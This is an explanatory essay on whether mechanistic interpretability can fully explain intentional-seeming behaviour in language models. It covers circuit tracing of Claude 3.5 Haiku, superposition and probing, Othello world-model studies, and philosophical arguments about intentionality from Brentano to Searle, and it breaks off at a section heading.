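# Can mechanistic interpretability fully explain intentional-seeming AI behaviour?

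## What would it mean to explain purposeful-looking AI behaviour mechanically?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network produces its outputs. Researchers identify parts inside the network and the causal role of each. The field exists because nobody designs the inner workings of a modern AI system. Engineers choose an architecture and a training procedure that adjusts billions of numbers, and the resulting system can translate or write code by methods they mostly do not know. Some of its behaviour also looks purposeful. Observers say that a system planned its answer, believed something false, wanted to please the user or hid what it was doing. Philosophers have argued for well over a century about whether a physical account of believing and wanting is possible, and interpretability researchers can now look inside machines that people describe in those terms.

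*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight language model that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Internal patterns for the words "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, before the model had produced the first word of the second line. The researchers had expected it to improvise and find a rhyme only when it reached the last word, because language models produce text one word or word fragment at a time. When they suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" patterns at the line break and added one for "green", taken from another poem, the probabilities for the last word shifted. The same change at any other position in the text had no effect. They found similar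 patterns in about half of the poems they examined.

People might naturally say that the model planned to end on "rabbit". To explain this behaviour, one could list every multiplication that led from the prompt to the word, or describe the steps in terms a person can follow: a rhyme sound, some candidate words, and a line that leads up to one of them. Neither explanation yet establishes that the pattern at the line break is about rabbits, the word "rabbit", or anything else. Even showing that the pattern is about the word would not establish that the model planned, because a model with no plans could also have such a pattern.

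### "About something" and "on purpose"

Philosophers use "intentionality" for the property of being about something. A belief that it is raining is about the rain, and a fear of dogs is about dogs, though nobody believes or fears these things on purpose. An intention in the everyday sense, such as intending to catch the next train home, is just one kind of intentional state. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) hold that representations inside a network have intentionality in the sense of aboutness, but specify that they are making no claim about intending or consciousness.

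The content of a state is what it is about, or what it presents as being the case. A belief, a hope and an intention can all have the same content. Philosophers call such states propositional attitudes because each is an attitude to a proposition, such as "the house is on fire". *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to distinguish believing something from intending to bring it about. An investigator who found only the content in somebody's head would not yet know whether the person believed the house was on fire or intended to set it on fire.

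The couplet raises the same difficulty. Developers first train language models to predict text, so a pattern for "rabbit" at the line break might reflect an aim to end the line with that word or a forecast that the line will probably end with it. The two would look alike in many experiments.

### How a transformer computes

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A program cuts the text into tokens, which are words, word fragments or punctuation marks, and looks up a long list of numbers for each one. These lists then pass through a stack of layers, most of which have two parts. The attention part moves information between positions, so that the list at the line break can receive information from the word "it" just before. The other part, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately and consists of neurons. A neuron multiplies each incoming number by a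 weight, adds up the products and passes the total through a simple function, for instance one that turns negative totals into zero. Each part adds its result to the list it received, and this running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, a final multiplication turns the list at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The program converts the scores into probabilities, picks a token, appends it to the text and begins again.

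A model's weights are fixed after training, but its activations, the numbers its layers compute, change with each prompt. Researchers mostly study the activations.

Reading activations neuron by neuron, the obvious approach, works badly. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from many laboratories, describes how the field first hoped to find one job for each neuron, then discovered that single neurons respond to several unrelated things. Attention heads, the units of the attention part, turned out to be no better. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more things than it has neurons by spreading each one over many neurons as a pattern, called a feature. These patterns are nearly at right angles to one another, so they interfere little.

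### A toy example with three neurons

Suppose that a layer has three neurons and must keep track of four things. Each gets its own pattern:

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "rabbit" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "habit" | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| "green" | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| a US state | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Neuron 1's activation rises for "rabbit" and "habit" and falls for the other two features, so the neuron has no single meaning. We can still read each feature from the pattern across all three neurons by multiplying their activations by the numbers in the feature's row, adding the products, dividing by three, and counting any negative result as zero. If only "rabbit" is present, at strength 2, the activations are (2, 2, 2). The reading for "rabbit" is then 2, and each of the others comes to −2/3, which counts as zero, so all four readings are correct.

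Now suppose "rabbit" is present at strength 2 and "habit" at strength 1. The activations are (3, 1, 1), and the readings are 5/3 and 1/3. The method identifies the right features but gets their strengths wrong because the patterns overlap. Overlap causes little error as long as few features are active at once, a condition researchers call sparsity. With thousands of neurons instead of three, a model can represent far more features with much less overlap between them.

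A probe is the simplest tool for reading such patterns. A researcher collects many prompts, labels each by whether it has some property, and trains a small classifier to predict the labels from the activations. In the toy layer, a probe for "rabbit" would learn something close to the first row of the table. Probes detect only the properties that researchers think to look for, and Sharkey and colleagues stress that they detect correlations. A probe can read information that the network never uses.

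Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder without choosing a question in advance. It is a second network that takes the activations, turns them into strengths for features from a large dictionary, and rebuilds the activations from those strengths. Training penalises both inaccurate rebuilding and having many features active. Researchers then label a feature by looking at the texts on which it is active. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that using the method still means assuming that features are sparse and combine by simple addition. In the toy layer, rebuilding from strengths of 5/3 and 1/3 gives (2, 4/3, 4/3), while the true activations were (3, 1, 1). The difference, (1, −1/3, −1/3), is the part of the activations that the features do not capture.

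An autoencoder describes activations at one place but doesn't show how the network computed them. A transcoder takes an MLP's input and predicts its output using sparse features, so researchers can substitute it for the MLP. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built a cross-layer version in *Circuit Tracing*. Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The one Lindsey and colleagues used on Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features. Researchers replace the MLPs with this transcoder and keep the original attention layers, which gives them a replacement model with more readable parts.

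Researchers use the replacement model to draw an attribution graph, which shows how features influenced one another and the output for one prompt. The number on each arrow is the activation of the source feature times the weight that connects it to the target. Suppose that a later feature in the toy network, "say rabbit", receives twice the activation of neuron 1 plus the activation of neuron 2. With activations of (3, 1, 1), it receives 7. The graph splits this total into 5 from "rabbit", 1/3 from "habit", and 5/3 from the part of the activations that the features missed, which appears as an error node. Nobody can interpret an error node, but including it makes the contributions add up to the correct total and shows how much of that total the features leave unexplained.

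Real graphs are much less tidy, and even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. Researchers therefore prune the graphs. Ameisen and colleagues typically cut the number of nodes tenfold and lose about a fifth of the behaviour that the graph accounted for. They also take the attention patterns from the original model as given, so the graph shows what information moved between positions but not why attention moved it. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

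The replacement model might also reach the same output by a different route from the original. To check, researchers intervene by changing an internal state of the original model and seeing whether the output changes as the graph predicts. In the toy network, simple arithmetic guarantees that removing the "rabbit" feature (subtracting 5/3 from each neuron) lowers the input to "say rabbit" from 7 to 2. In a real network, later layers may cancel or amplify a change, so the prediction can fail. For that reason, Lindsey and colleagues put most trust in effects on the model's actual outputs.

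In their clearest demonstration, the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered Austin. The graph showed features for Texas active between Dallas and Austin, alongside a more direct path. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features that they had found with a matching prompt about Oakland, the model answered Sacramento. If it had merely memorised that Dallas goes with Austin, this swap should not have worked.

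### Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition

Kola Ayonrinde, of the UK AI Security Institute, and Louis Jaburi, an independent researcher, require a mechanistic explanation of a network's behaviour to be model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. All but the first term come from the philosophy of science, and each of the four requirements excludes something that people often offer as an explanation.

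A model-level explanation concerns the network itself, which turns text into probabilities for the next token. It leaves out the surrounding system, which includes the rule for picking a token, the tools, and any other models involved. Explaining an agent's behaviour by reading its written-out reasoning is a system-level explanation. The restriction to the model is a drawback for explaining purposeful behaviour, because Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves hold that systems are what act in the world. They accept that a model-level account may not be enough for a system that runs a model in long loops or combines many agents.

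An ontic explanation refers to things that exist. An appendix to the longer version of *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) gives an example that fails this test, in which a pen falls off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle and the bottle pushed the pen. This explanation is causal, but it isn't ontic because there is no aether. An explanation of a network could fail in the same way if it cites a feature that exists only in the autoencoder's dictionary and plays no part in the model.

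A causal-mechanistic explanation traces every step from cause to effect. The law that all metals expand when heated is not a mechanistic explanation of why a hot rod got longer. The mechanism is that the rod's atoms vibrate more and move further apart. Correlations don't qualify either, since ice cream sales and shark attacks rise together without either causing the other. Purposes are also insufficient. "The heart exists to pump blood" gives a function but omits the valves and muscles. Similarly, "the model chose those words in order to reach a rhyme" explains the choice by its purpose. This may well be true, but it isn't mechanistic until somebody traces the path from the word "it" through the line break to "rabbit".

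*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes a falsifiable explanation as one that yields testable predictions. The account of the couplet meets this standard because it predicts that suppressing the "rabbit" pattern at the line break will change the ending. If the ending had stayed the same, that would have counted against the account.

None of the four requirements mentions belief or desire. Aboutness still enters indirectly, because Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe the ideal explanation of a network as a series of computations over representations, and a representation has to be about something.

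### Four standards for "fully explain"

The least demanding standard for a full explanation is to reproduce every output from known arithmetic, which anyone who holds the weights can already do. When the program picks tokens at random, the weights still determine the probabilities. Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe that researchers can measure a network exactly, repeat any experiment perfectly and change any number inside it, and they compare this position to that of a physicist who could see and move every atom. The arithmetic therefore accounts for everything about the couplet, and if "fully explain" meant only this, the answer to this report's question would have been yes before anyone drew an attribution graph.

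A more useful standard is an account that a human can follow, since reading through billions of multiplications would not teach anyone why the line ended on "rabbit". Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer that had learned modular addition, which is how hours add up on a clock face. A person might use simple carries, but the network used a method based on Fourier transforms, which combine waves. Researchers had access to every weight, yet they understood this method only after reverse-engineering the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect understanding with compression because a good explanation is shorter than what it explains, though they add that a shorter version, such as a zip file, need not make anything clearer. They also require the steps of the explanation to match the steps inside the model, which is stricter than requiring the same outputs.

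How short and exact such an account should be depends on its purpose. Steering a model's tone requires less detail than guaranteeing that the model will never do a certain thing. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve other practical goals. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that humans could understand everything important that a network does, but whether they could is an open question.

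Any account that a human can follow uses labels such as "Texas" or "rabbit", so a third standard is to determine what the internal states are about. Williams and colleagues complain that researchers use "feature" both for the internal pattern and for the property it stands for. Philosophers call the pattern the vehicle and what it represents the content. The network's arithmetic operates only on vehicles, so describing it leaves open what makes a given vehicle represent cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things. The "green" feature in the poetry experiments was active on the word "green" in many contexts, including misspellings, which suggests that it represents the word but does little to rule out the colour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow three tests from a 2023 paper by Harding: the activations must carry information about the property, the network must use that information, and it must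 be possible to make the network misrepresent the property by patching in the wrong activations. Researchers can run all three as experiments, but it is disputed whether passing them is enough to determine a single content.

The most demanding standard is to show whether the system has beliefs or goals. Even if everyone agreed that the pattern at the line break is about the word "rabbit", we would still need to show that the model aims at the word, beyond the pattern making it more likely. Williams and colleagues call it highly controversial whether even the most advanced models have beliefs, goals or intentions. Much safety work depends on the answer. Philosophers usually define deceiving as intentionally causing a false belief, and lying as asserting something one does not believe. A tool that claims to detect lies from a model's internals therefore needs a theory of belief, unlike one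 that only flags false statements.

These standards are not strictly ordered. A philosopher who thinks that having beliefs means behaving in the right patterns could credit a model with beliefs even if nobody can read its internal workings. The same finding can also matter a great deal for one standard and hardly at all for another. Large error nodes, for example, count against the claim that a human can follow the account, but have no bearing on whether the arithmetic is complete. An attribution graph with no error nodes would not by itself refute the traditional arguments against a physical explanation of intentionality, because those arguments concern content and attitudes. Whether mechanistic interpretability can fully explain purposeful-looking behaviour, and whether what it leaves out is a limit in principle, therefore depends on which of the four standards is applied.

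## Why have philosophers argued that intentionality cannot be explained in physical terms?

The traditional arguments against a physical account of intentionality have different targets. Few of the philosophers who made them denied that a chain of physical causes leads from a person's brain to what the person does. Donald Davidson denied that strict laws could connect beliefs and desires with physical states, and John Searle denied that running a program is enough to give a machine states that are really about anything. A discovery inside a network could count against one of these claims without affecting the other.

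### Thinking about what does not exist

The modern debate starts with Franz Brentano, who wanted to give psychology a scientific foundation. In the first volume of *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* (1874), he looked for a feature that distinguishes what psychology studies from what physics studies. Drawing on a medieval idea, he argued that every mental phenomenon has an object within it. When we hear, we hear something, and when we desire, we desire something. He thought physical phenomena show nothing like this.

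Philosophers today usually give the argument that goes under his name in roughly this form:

1. To think about something is to stand in a relation to it.
2. A physical relation needs both its terms. One house cannot be larger than another unless the other house exists too.
3. People think about centaurs, and there are no centaurs.
4. So thinking about something is not a physical relation.

Tim Crane argues in *Brentano's concept of intentional inexistence* that Brentano could not have meant this in 1874. At that time, Brentano held that science, including physics, deals only with appearances such as light and sound, which are signs of a reality that nobody can know in itself. He took the object of a thought to be one of these appearances, existing in the thinking, so a thought about a centaur was no harder to explain than a thought about a horse. The example of the houses comes from remarks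 he added in 1911, after he came to believe that thoughts can reach real things outside the mind. Even then, he only doubted whether thinking is a relation, and suggested calling it "quasi-relational".

It is also unclear whether Brentano was arguing against physicalism. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Brentano, Franz Clemens (1838–1917)* (1998) takes his thesis to imply that no physical science can absorb or replace psychology, whereas Crane maintains that he was not concerned with physicalism in the modern sense. Brentano did accept that a reality beyond the appearances causes our sensations.

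The philosopher Edmund Husserl answered the puzzle by rejecting the first premise. On his view, when someone thinks about a centaur, there is only an act of thinking with a certain content, and no object to which the thinker is related. Similarly, a drawing can depict a centaur although no centaur exists, and nobody concludes from this that the drawing is more than ink on paper. This answers the argument as it stands, but it doesn't explain what gives a state its content. The drawing gets its content from people who already have thoughts about centaurs, but not all thoughts can get their content that way. Naturalistic theories of content look for the source in causes, information or biological function.

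Brentano's puzzle gives no reason to expect a gap in the causal explanation of a reverse-engineered network. When a model writes about centaurs, the activations involved are real, and an attribution graph can trace their effects. But researchers cannot work out what every feature is about by finding the thing in the world that activates it, because there are no centaurs to activate a centaur feature.

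### Sentences about belief that will not translate

In the 1950s the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm turned Brentano's thesis about mental phenomena into a thesis about language. In *Perceiving* (1957), he calls a sentence intentional if it has any of three marks. The first is that neither the sentence nor its denial implies that the thing it mentions exists or that it doesn't. "Diogenes looked for an honest man" has this mark because it leaves open whether there are any honest men, whereas "Diogenes sits in his tub" implies that there is a tub. The second is that neither the sentence nor its denial implies that the claim embedded in it is true or that it is false. Whether or not James believes that there are tigers in India, there may or may not be tigers there. The third is that replacing a name with another name for the same thing can make a true sentence false. In 1944 most people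 knew that Eisenhower was in command, but they did not know that the man who would succeed Truman as president was in command, even though Eisenhower was that man.

We use such sentences about machines too. Chisholm's example is "The cash register knows that 7 and 5 are 12", which we can replace without loss by saying that if you press the keys marked 7 and 5, the register produces a slip marked 12. He argues that nobody can do the same for people:

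1. We can describe everything non-psychological without intentional sentences.
2. To describe believing, wanting or perceiving, we need either intentional sentences or special terms that we need for nothing else.
3. So we cannot restate descriptions of these attitudes in the terms we use for physical things.

Chisholm supports the second premise by citing failed attempts to do without concepts such as belief. Rudolf Carnap had proposed, in effect, that a word covers whatever its speaker is willing to apply it to. Suppose that Karl, who speaks German, mistakes a fox for a dog and calls it "Hund". Carnap's definition then wrongly implies that Karl's word "Hund" covers the fox. We could say instead that the word covers whatever meets the condition Karl *believes* a thing must meet before he applies it, but then the definition relies on belief, which it was supposed to help us avoid.

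The same problem arises for expectation, which Chisholm considered his opponents' best hope. Suppose we define expecting to meet one's aunt at the railway station as being in a bodily state that meeting her there would satisfy. Jones might meet his aunt there but take her for someone else. If we add that he must recognise her, he might still think the station is the bus terminal and be surprised to find her. Each repair to the definition needs another intentional word, such as "takes" or "believes".

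Hans Reichenbach's attempt to explain intentionality in physical terms closely resembles the way researchers now train probes. He suggested that to take something to be a dog is to be in a bodily state that one is in whenever a dog stimulates one's senses. Being alive is such a state, so by this test any living person is taking something to be a dog. Reichenbach then required all the neural properties that a person must have whenever a dog is the stimulus. This allowed for mistaking a fox for a dog, but it meant nobody could see a dog and fail to take it for one. A probe has the same weakness if its labels record only which prompts mention dogs. It learns what correlates with dogs in the text, which may differ from what correlates with the model's treating something as a dog.

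Chisholm allowed that some simple expectations in infants and animals might be definable in physical terms. He concluded only that there was "some justification" for Brentano's thesis until someone carried out the programme.

A run of failed definitions is weak evidence that no physical explanation exists. Physicists discovered that lightning is an electrical discharge, and they did not need the word "lightning" to mean that beforehand. Similarly, Chisholm's cases suggest that "believes" does not mean anything purely behavioural, but they leave open what a belief is.

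Other critics object to Chisholm's marks of intentionality. *Intencionalidad y filosofía analítica. Brentano (y la fenomenología) vs Chisholm* argues that he confuses intentionality with intensionality (with an s), a logical feature of certain sentences, including some that have nothing to do with minds. For example, eight is necessarily greater than seven, but the number of planets, which is eight, is not necessarily greater than seven, because there might have been only six planets. *Chisholm on Brentano's thesis* finds a technical flaw in some of his definitions, which count a sentence as intentional but its negation as non-intentional.

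Researchers who reverse-engineer a network replace "the model knows that Austin is the capital of Texas" with an account of how the Texas features raise the probability of "Austin", much as Chisholm did with the cash register, but on a vast scale. If they succeeded everywhere, they would have described the model's workings without intentional sentences, but they would not have shown that it has no beliefs. A complete description of a human brain would presumably contain no such sentences either, and Chisholm claims that we could not learn from such a description what the person believes.

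In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) agreed that nobody can explain the intentional vocabulary in other terms. He observed that one could conclude from this either that talk of beliefs and desires is indispensable and deserves its own science, or that such talk is baseless and a science of it would be empty. Quine drew the second conclusion.

His reasons start from quotation. When we repeat somebody's exact words, we report a physical event much as we might report a bird call. When we say in our own words what somebody said, we put ourselves in the speaker's place and say what would come naturally to us there. How far we may depart from the original depends on why we are reporting it. Attributing a belief is a similar performance with even less to check it against, and people do it with mice. From there the argument runs:

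1. Nobody can explain the intentional vocabulary in other terms.
2. To take this vocabulary at face value, we must suppose that there is a correct translation of another person's words even where everything the person is disposed to say leaves the matter open.
3. Supposing this adds little to science.
4. So a description of what there ultimately is should mention only the physical constitution and behaviour of organisms, and no beliefs.

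Quine did not ask anybody to give up such talk in daily life, where he thought it was here to stay.

Quine's opponents can answer him using his own standard for what exists. He accepts numbers and classes, which nobody can see or touch, because they help to organise the sciences. Beliefs may be justified in the same way if talking about them lets us predict what people will do when we have no workable physical account. Quine could reply that being useful in practice is different from being useful for stating the laws of nature, so the dispute depends on how much a serious science of behaviour needs beliefs.

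Quine's position is the most favourable to mechanistic explanation. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, ended a line of a couplet with "rabbit". Quine would say that once somebody has described the activations at the line break and their effects, science has no further fact to find about whether the model planned that ending, so the mechanistic explanation would be complete.

### Rationality and strict laws

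Davidson kept beliefs, denied that they reduce to anything physical, and still held that they belong to the physical world. Davidson, in *Mental Events* (1970), begins with three principles that seem to conflict:

1. Some mental events cause physical events or result from them. A decision can lead to the sinking of a ship.
2. Wherever one event causes another, some strict law covers the two.
3. There are no strict laws by which anyone can predict and explain mental events.

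The first two appear to imply that strict laws do cover mental events. Davidson removes the conflict by distinguishing an event from the ways we describe it. An event has the same causes and effects however we describe it, but a law applies to it only under the right description. For example, "the eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79" and "the cause of the destruction of Pompeii" describe the same event, but to bring it under a law, a physicist needs a description in terms of pressure and molten rock.

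This gives him an argument that mental events are physical. Suppose that a decision causes an arm to move. Some strict law covers the two events, and since there are no strict laws about mental events as such, it must be a physical law. An event that falls under a physical law has a physical description, so the decision is a physical event. Davidson calls this position anomalous monism. It is monism because there is only one kind of event, and anomalous because the mental falls under no strict law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism* explains that most earlier philosophers who identified mental events with physical events thought the claim needed evidence of laws connecting the two. Davidson's argument instead depends on there being no such laws.

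Why should there be none? Davidson compares beliefs with lengths. If one rod is longer than a second, and the second is longer than a third, then the first must be longer than the third. We would not treat an apparent exception as an ordinary discovery about rods, because without this rule we could hardly make sense of length at all. The rule that plays this part for beliefs and desires is that they must fit together in a reasonably rational way. His case against laws connecting the mental and the physical then goes as follows:

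1. We can attribute a belief to somebody only as part of a pattern of beliefs, desires and intentions that makes reasonable sense.
2. As evidence comes in, we must stand ready to revise any attribution in order to keep the pattern rational.
3. Physical theory has no such requirement. We attribute physical states on the basis of physical evidence and physical laws.
4. A strict law connecting a belief with a physical state would oblige us to attribute the belief whenever the state occurred, whatever the rest of the pattern looked like.
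5. So there are no strict laws of this kind.

Suppose researchers found a pattern of activations that appeared whenever a model seemed to believe that Austin is the capital of Texas. One day the pattern appears, but the model addresses letters for the Texas government to Dallas, explains why Dallas became the capital, and corrects anyone who says it is Austin. We would probably conclude that the model didn't believe Austin was the capital on this occasion, and that the pattern was a less reliable sign of the belief than we had thought. Davidson argues that we are always entitled to revise our interpretation in this way.

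Davidson denies less than people often suppose. He accepts that rough generalisations from physical states to mental ones can be good evidence, and that two events alike in every physical respect must also be alike mentally. He also allows that some physical description might fit exactly the events that fall under a mental term, though it might be a long and uninformative list. But he thinks that someone who knew the entire physical history of the world might still be unable to predict or explain a single mental event described in mental terms. He concedes that nothing he says about irreducibility is a proof.

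Davidson's argument is most open to challenge in its reliance on strict laws. A geologist can explain why a cliff collapsed without an exceptionless law about cliffs, and Davidson himself supposes that most practical knowledge, and most science, consists of generalisations that nobody could make precise without changing vocabulary. So the lack of strict laws does not make beliefs harder to explain than cliffs. Davidson can answer that beliefs lack strict laws for a different reason, because a demand for rationality governs how we describe beliefs but not how we describe cliffs. That seems right, but it shows only that explanations of belief must meet a further standard. Interpretability researchers can mostly accept this, because they try to trace causes and make testable predictions and seldom look for exceptionless laws. It would matter to anyone who wanted an infallible detector of beliefs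 or lies.

*A Dilemma for Davidson's Anomalous Monism* argues that Davidson's metaphysical view of events and descriptions leads either to the reduction he wanted to avoid, in which kinds of mental event are identical with kinds of physical event, or to a form of dualism. Another common worry is that if physical laws alone determine what an event causes, it seems to make no difference to the arm's movement that its cause was a decision.

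### Programs and borrowed meaning

The argument in *Mental Events* does not depend on what a believer is made of, so a machine whose behaviour formed a sufficiently rational pattern might qualify as a believer. Searle's best-known argument, in *Minds, Brains and Programs* (1980), is about machines. The paper defends two propositions. The first, which Searle takes to be an empirical fact, is that causal features of the brain produce intentionality in humans and animals. The second is that running a computer program is never enough by itself to produce intentionality.

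To support the second, Searle imagines that he is locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and rules in English for matching one batch with another. He knows no Chinese, and the rules refer only to the shapes of the symbols. By following the rules, he produces strings of symbols that people outside accept as sensible answers to their questions, but he understands neither the questions nor the answers.

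The argument has five steps:

1. A program works on symbols by their form alone.
2. A person could carry out the program of a machine that seems to understand Chinese without understanding any Chinese.
3. So running a program is not enough for intentionality.
4. Brains do produce intentionality, through their causal powers.
5. So a machine with intentionality would need causal powers equal to those of a brain, and a program alone would not provide them.

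Searle also distinguishes between kinds of aboutness. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), he says that words have derived intentionality, which comes from the more basic, intrinsic (or "original", as other philosophers call it) intentionality of the mind or brain. The word "rabbit" is about rabbits because people use it that way, while a person's thought about a rabbit doesn't need anyone else to give it meaning. Jafarov (2019), in a dissertation on Searle's notion of intentionality, lists a third kind, "as if" intentionality. For example, when we say that water tries to find the lowest point, we speak as if it had an aim, though it has none.

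On this view, the couplet about the rabbit has derived intentionality, which comes from the people who wrote the training text and those who read the output. To say that the model planned its rhyme would be to speak "as if" it had intentionality. This would not change if a researcher gave the label "rabbit" to a pattern at the line break, because the label gets its meaning from the researcher.

Many critics answer that the man is only part of a larger system, and that the whole room, including the rulebook and the symbols, might understand Chinese even though he does not. Searle replied that the man could memorise the rules and follow them in his head, and he still would not understand a word of Chinese. His critics respond that his head would then contain two systems, only one of which speaks English. Searle's own view of the brain gives them some support. According to SIUE's *Searle*, a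 set of university course notes, he held that minds emerge from neural activity although single neurons have no mentality. If a brain can understand what none of its neurons understands, the man's failure to understand Chinese proves little about whether the whole room understands it.

Daniel Dennett rejected the distinction between original and derived intentionality, arguing that natural selection shaped human brains much as engineers shape machines, so our aims are no more original than a machine's. Another weakness in Searle's argument is that he does not identify which "causal powers" matter. A language model lacks them if they depend on the chemistry of neurons, but it might have them if they depend on how the parts of a system affect one another. In that case, researchers could use attribution graphs to find out.

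Davidson and Searle nevertheless agree that behaviour has a complete physical explanation. Davidson expects physics to provide a closed system that covers every physical event, including the movement of an arm. According to Quillette (2025), Searle rejected the dualist idea that mind and matter are distinct substances, and he thought that certain brain processes are sufficient for intentionality. In his thought experiment, the man in the room already has every rule in plain English and can trace how each answer came from its question. Researchers who turned a language model into a rulebook of this kind would therefore recreate the situation Searle described, which would not refute his argument.

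The same success would provide physical descriptions of more events, as Davidson predicts. Refuting him would require a law that ties an attitude to a physical state so strictly that no later evidence about the system's other attitudes could lead us to withdraw the attribution. To refute Searle, one would have to show that running the right program is enough for understanding, and even a complete list of the program's steps doesn't show that.

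### Consciousness as the source of content

Searle also suspected that only beings capable of conscious states can have intentional ones, though he said he did not know how to demonstrate this. The view that intentionality has its source in conscious experience is now called phenomenal intentionality. Brentano was a forerunner of this view. In his 1874 book, he treated the objects of thought as data of consciousness, and Crane points out that he took every mental act to be directed at itself as well as at its main object.

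One way to argue for the view begins with how definite our thoughts seem to be:

1. Somebody who thinks about a rabbit is thinking about a rabbit, and not about a collection of rabbit parts.
2. Everything physical about the thinker, such as the causes of the thought and the behaviour it leads to, fits both descriptions, because wherever there is a rabbit there are rabbit parts.
3. The conscious experience of having the thought settles which of the two it is about.
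4. So the content of thoughts depends, at least in the first place, on conscious experience.

Supporters of naturalistic theories of content reject the second premise and hold that the right causes or functions can single out the rabbit. The third premise is also open to doubt, because no explanation of how an experience could rule out rabbit parts is widely accepted among philosophers. Beliefs that are not conscious at the time are another problem, since a sleeping person still believes that Paris is in France. Defenders of the argument usually say that such a belief has its content because the person could bring it to mind, but then the content depends on an experience that the person may never have. Dennett reversed the order and treated consciousness as an advanced product of mental life, with intentionality already present in simpler forms.

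Someone who accepts phenomenal intentionality can also accept that behaviour has physical causes, and even that strict laws connect brains and thoughts. If experience is physical, the view is compatible with a wholly physical account of content. But it implies that a machine without experience has no states that are about anything in their own right. Two researchers could therefore agree on every arrow in the attribution graph for the couplet, and on the result of every intervention, but disagree about whether the pattern at the line break is really about the word "rabbit", because one thinks the model is conscious and the other does not.

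## What makes an internal state of a network about one thing rather than another?

Naturalistic theories of content aim to explain, in terms a natural scientist could accept, what relation makes a state about something. The main candidates are carrying information, having the right causes, having a function acquired through a history of selection, and playing a certain role among other states. Such a theory must also allow for mistakes, because a state that could never be wrong would merely respond to things, as ice responds to warmth by melting.

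A theory on which a state is about whatever causes it has trouble explaining mistakes. Suppose a certain state occurs in Anna's brain whenever she sees a horse, and also when she sees a cow on a dark night. We want to say that the state means "horse" and that she is wrong about the cow. But on this theory her state is about horses-or-cows-on-dark-nights, so she was right both times. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* points out that it also arises where nobody believes anything false. For example, asking somebody what kind of animal Fido is may cause a thought about dogs, but the thought isn't about the question.

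### A network trained on Othello moves

The board game Othello is a small case for testing the theories. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A record of the game, such as "F5, D6, C3", lists the squares played but not the colours of the discs.

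In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer to continue such records with legal moves. They trained it on 20 million games generated by a program that chose legal moves at random, and gave it neither the rules nor the board. On new games, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To rule out memorisation, they trained another copy without any game that opened on C5, and its predictions were still illegal 0.02% of the time.

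Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which base their answer on weighted sums of the activations, were wrong more than 20% of the time at every layer. Probes with an extra layer of neurons were wrong only 1.7% of the time at the network's best layer, but the same kind of probe was wrong about 26% of the time on an untrained network. They concluded that the trained network represents the board non-linearly.

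Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the same network but labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), instead of by colour. With these labels, a linear probe gave the right answer for up to 99.6% of squares, compared with at most 75% when the labels were black and white.

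Simple arithmetic can account for the difference. Suppose the activations contain one number, *m*, which is 1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and another, *t*, which is 1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. A linear probe for "black" computes a score *am* + *bt* + *k*, and it should be positive for black discs and negative for white ones:

| Player to move | Disc | *m* | *t* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
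| Black | black | 1 | 1 | *a* + *b* + *k* |
| White | black | −1 | −1 | −*a* − *b* + *k* |
| Black | white | −1 | 1 | −*a* + *b* + *k* |
| White | white | 1 | −1 | *a* − *b* + *k* |

The two scores for black discs add up to 2*k*, and so do the two scores for white discs. The first sum would have to be positive and the second negative, so no linear probe can separate black discs from white ones. A non-linear probe can, because the product of *m* and *t* is 1 for every black disc and −1 for every white one.

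Later studies mostly support the finding that such networks keep track of the board. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) reports evidence for it from seven model families, including LLaMA-2 and Mistral, using a method meant to avoid weaknesses in the earlier probing. *How GPT learns layer by layer* (2025) cautions that linear probes measure how accessible a property is and do not separate overlapping features.

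The pattern that the linear probe found for "mine" cannot simply mean "black", because white discs produce it on White's turn. The theories of content give different answers on whether the network also represents colour, through the combination of ownership and turn that the non-linear probe reads.

### Carrying information

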